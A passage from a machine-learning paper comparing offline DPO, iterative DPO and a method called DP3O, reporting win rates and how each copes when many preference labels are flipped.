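With the original labels, DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. A separate reward model therefore accounts for a large part of iterative DPO's advantage, and new responses may account for the rest. Iterative DPO needed all three rounds to get ahead, with average win rates of 41.2% after the first and 61.8% after the second. DP3O did worse when its probabilities came from a DPO-trained policy instead of the reward model, which is further evidence that the separate reward model contributes to the advantage.

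With 45% of preference labels reversed, iterative DPO won only 16.8% of comparisons with its starting model. At this noise level, a pair that people would decide correctly 73.1% of the time has the correct label only 52.3% of the time, so the labels give the reward model very little information. The reward model can still rank one response first and another last, and iterative DPO treats this ranking as certain. DP3O keeps probabilities near 50% when the reward model is uncertain, so the same errors have less effect. New human comparisons of the model's own responses could correct a bad reward estimate, but this experiment used the same reward model to label every round, and the average win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third.
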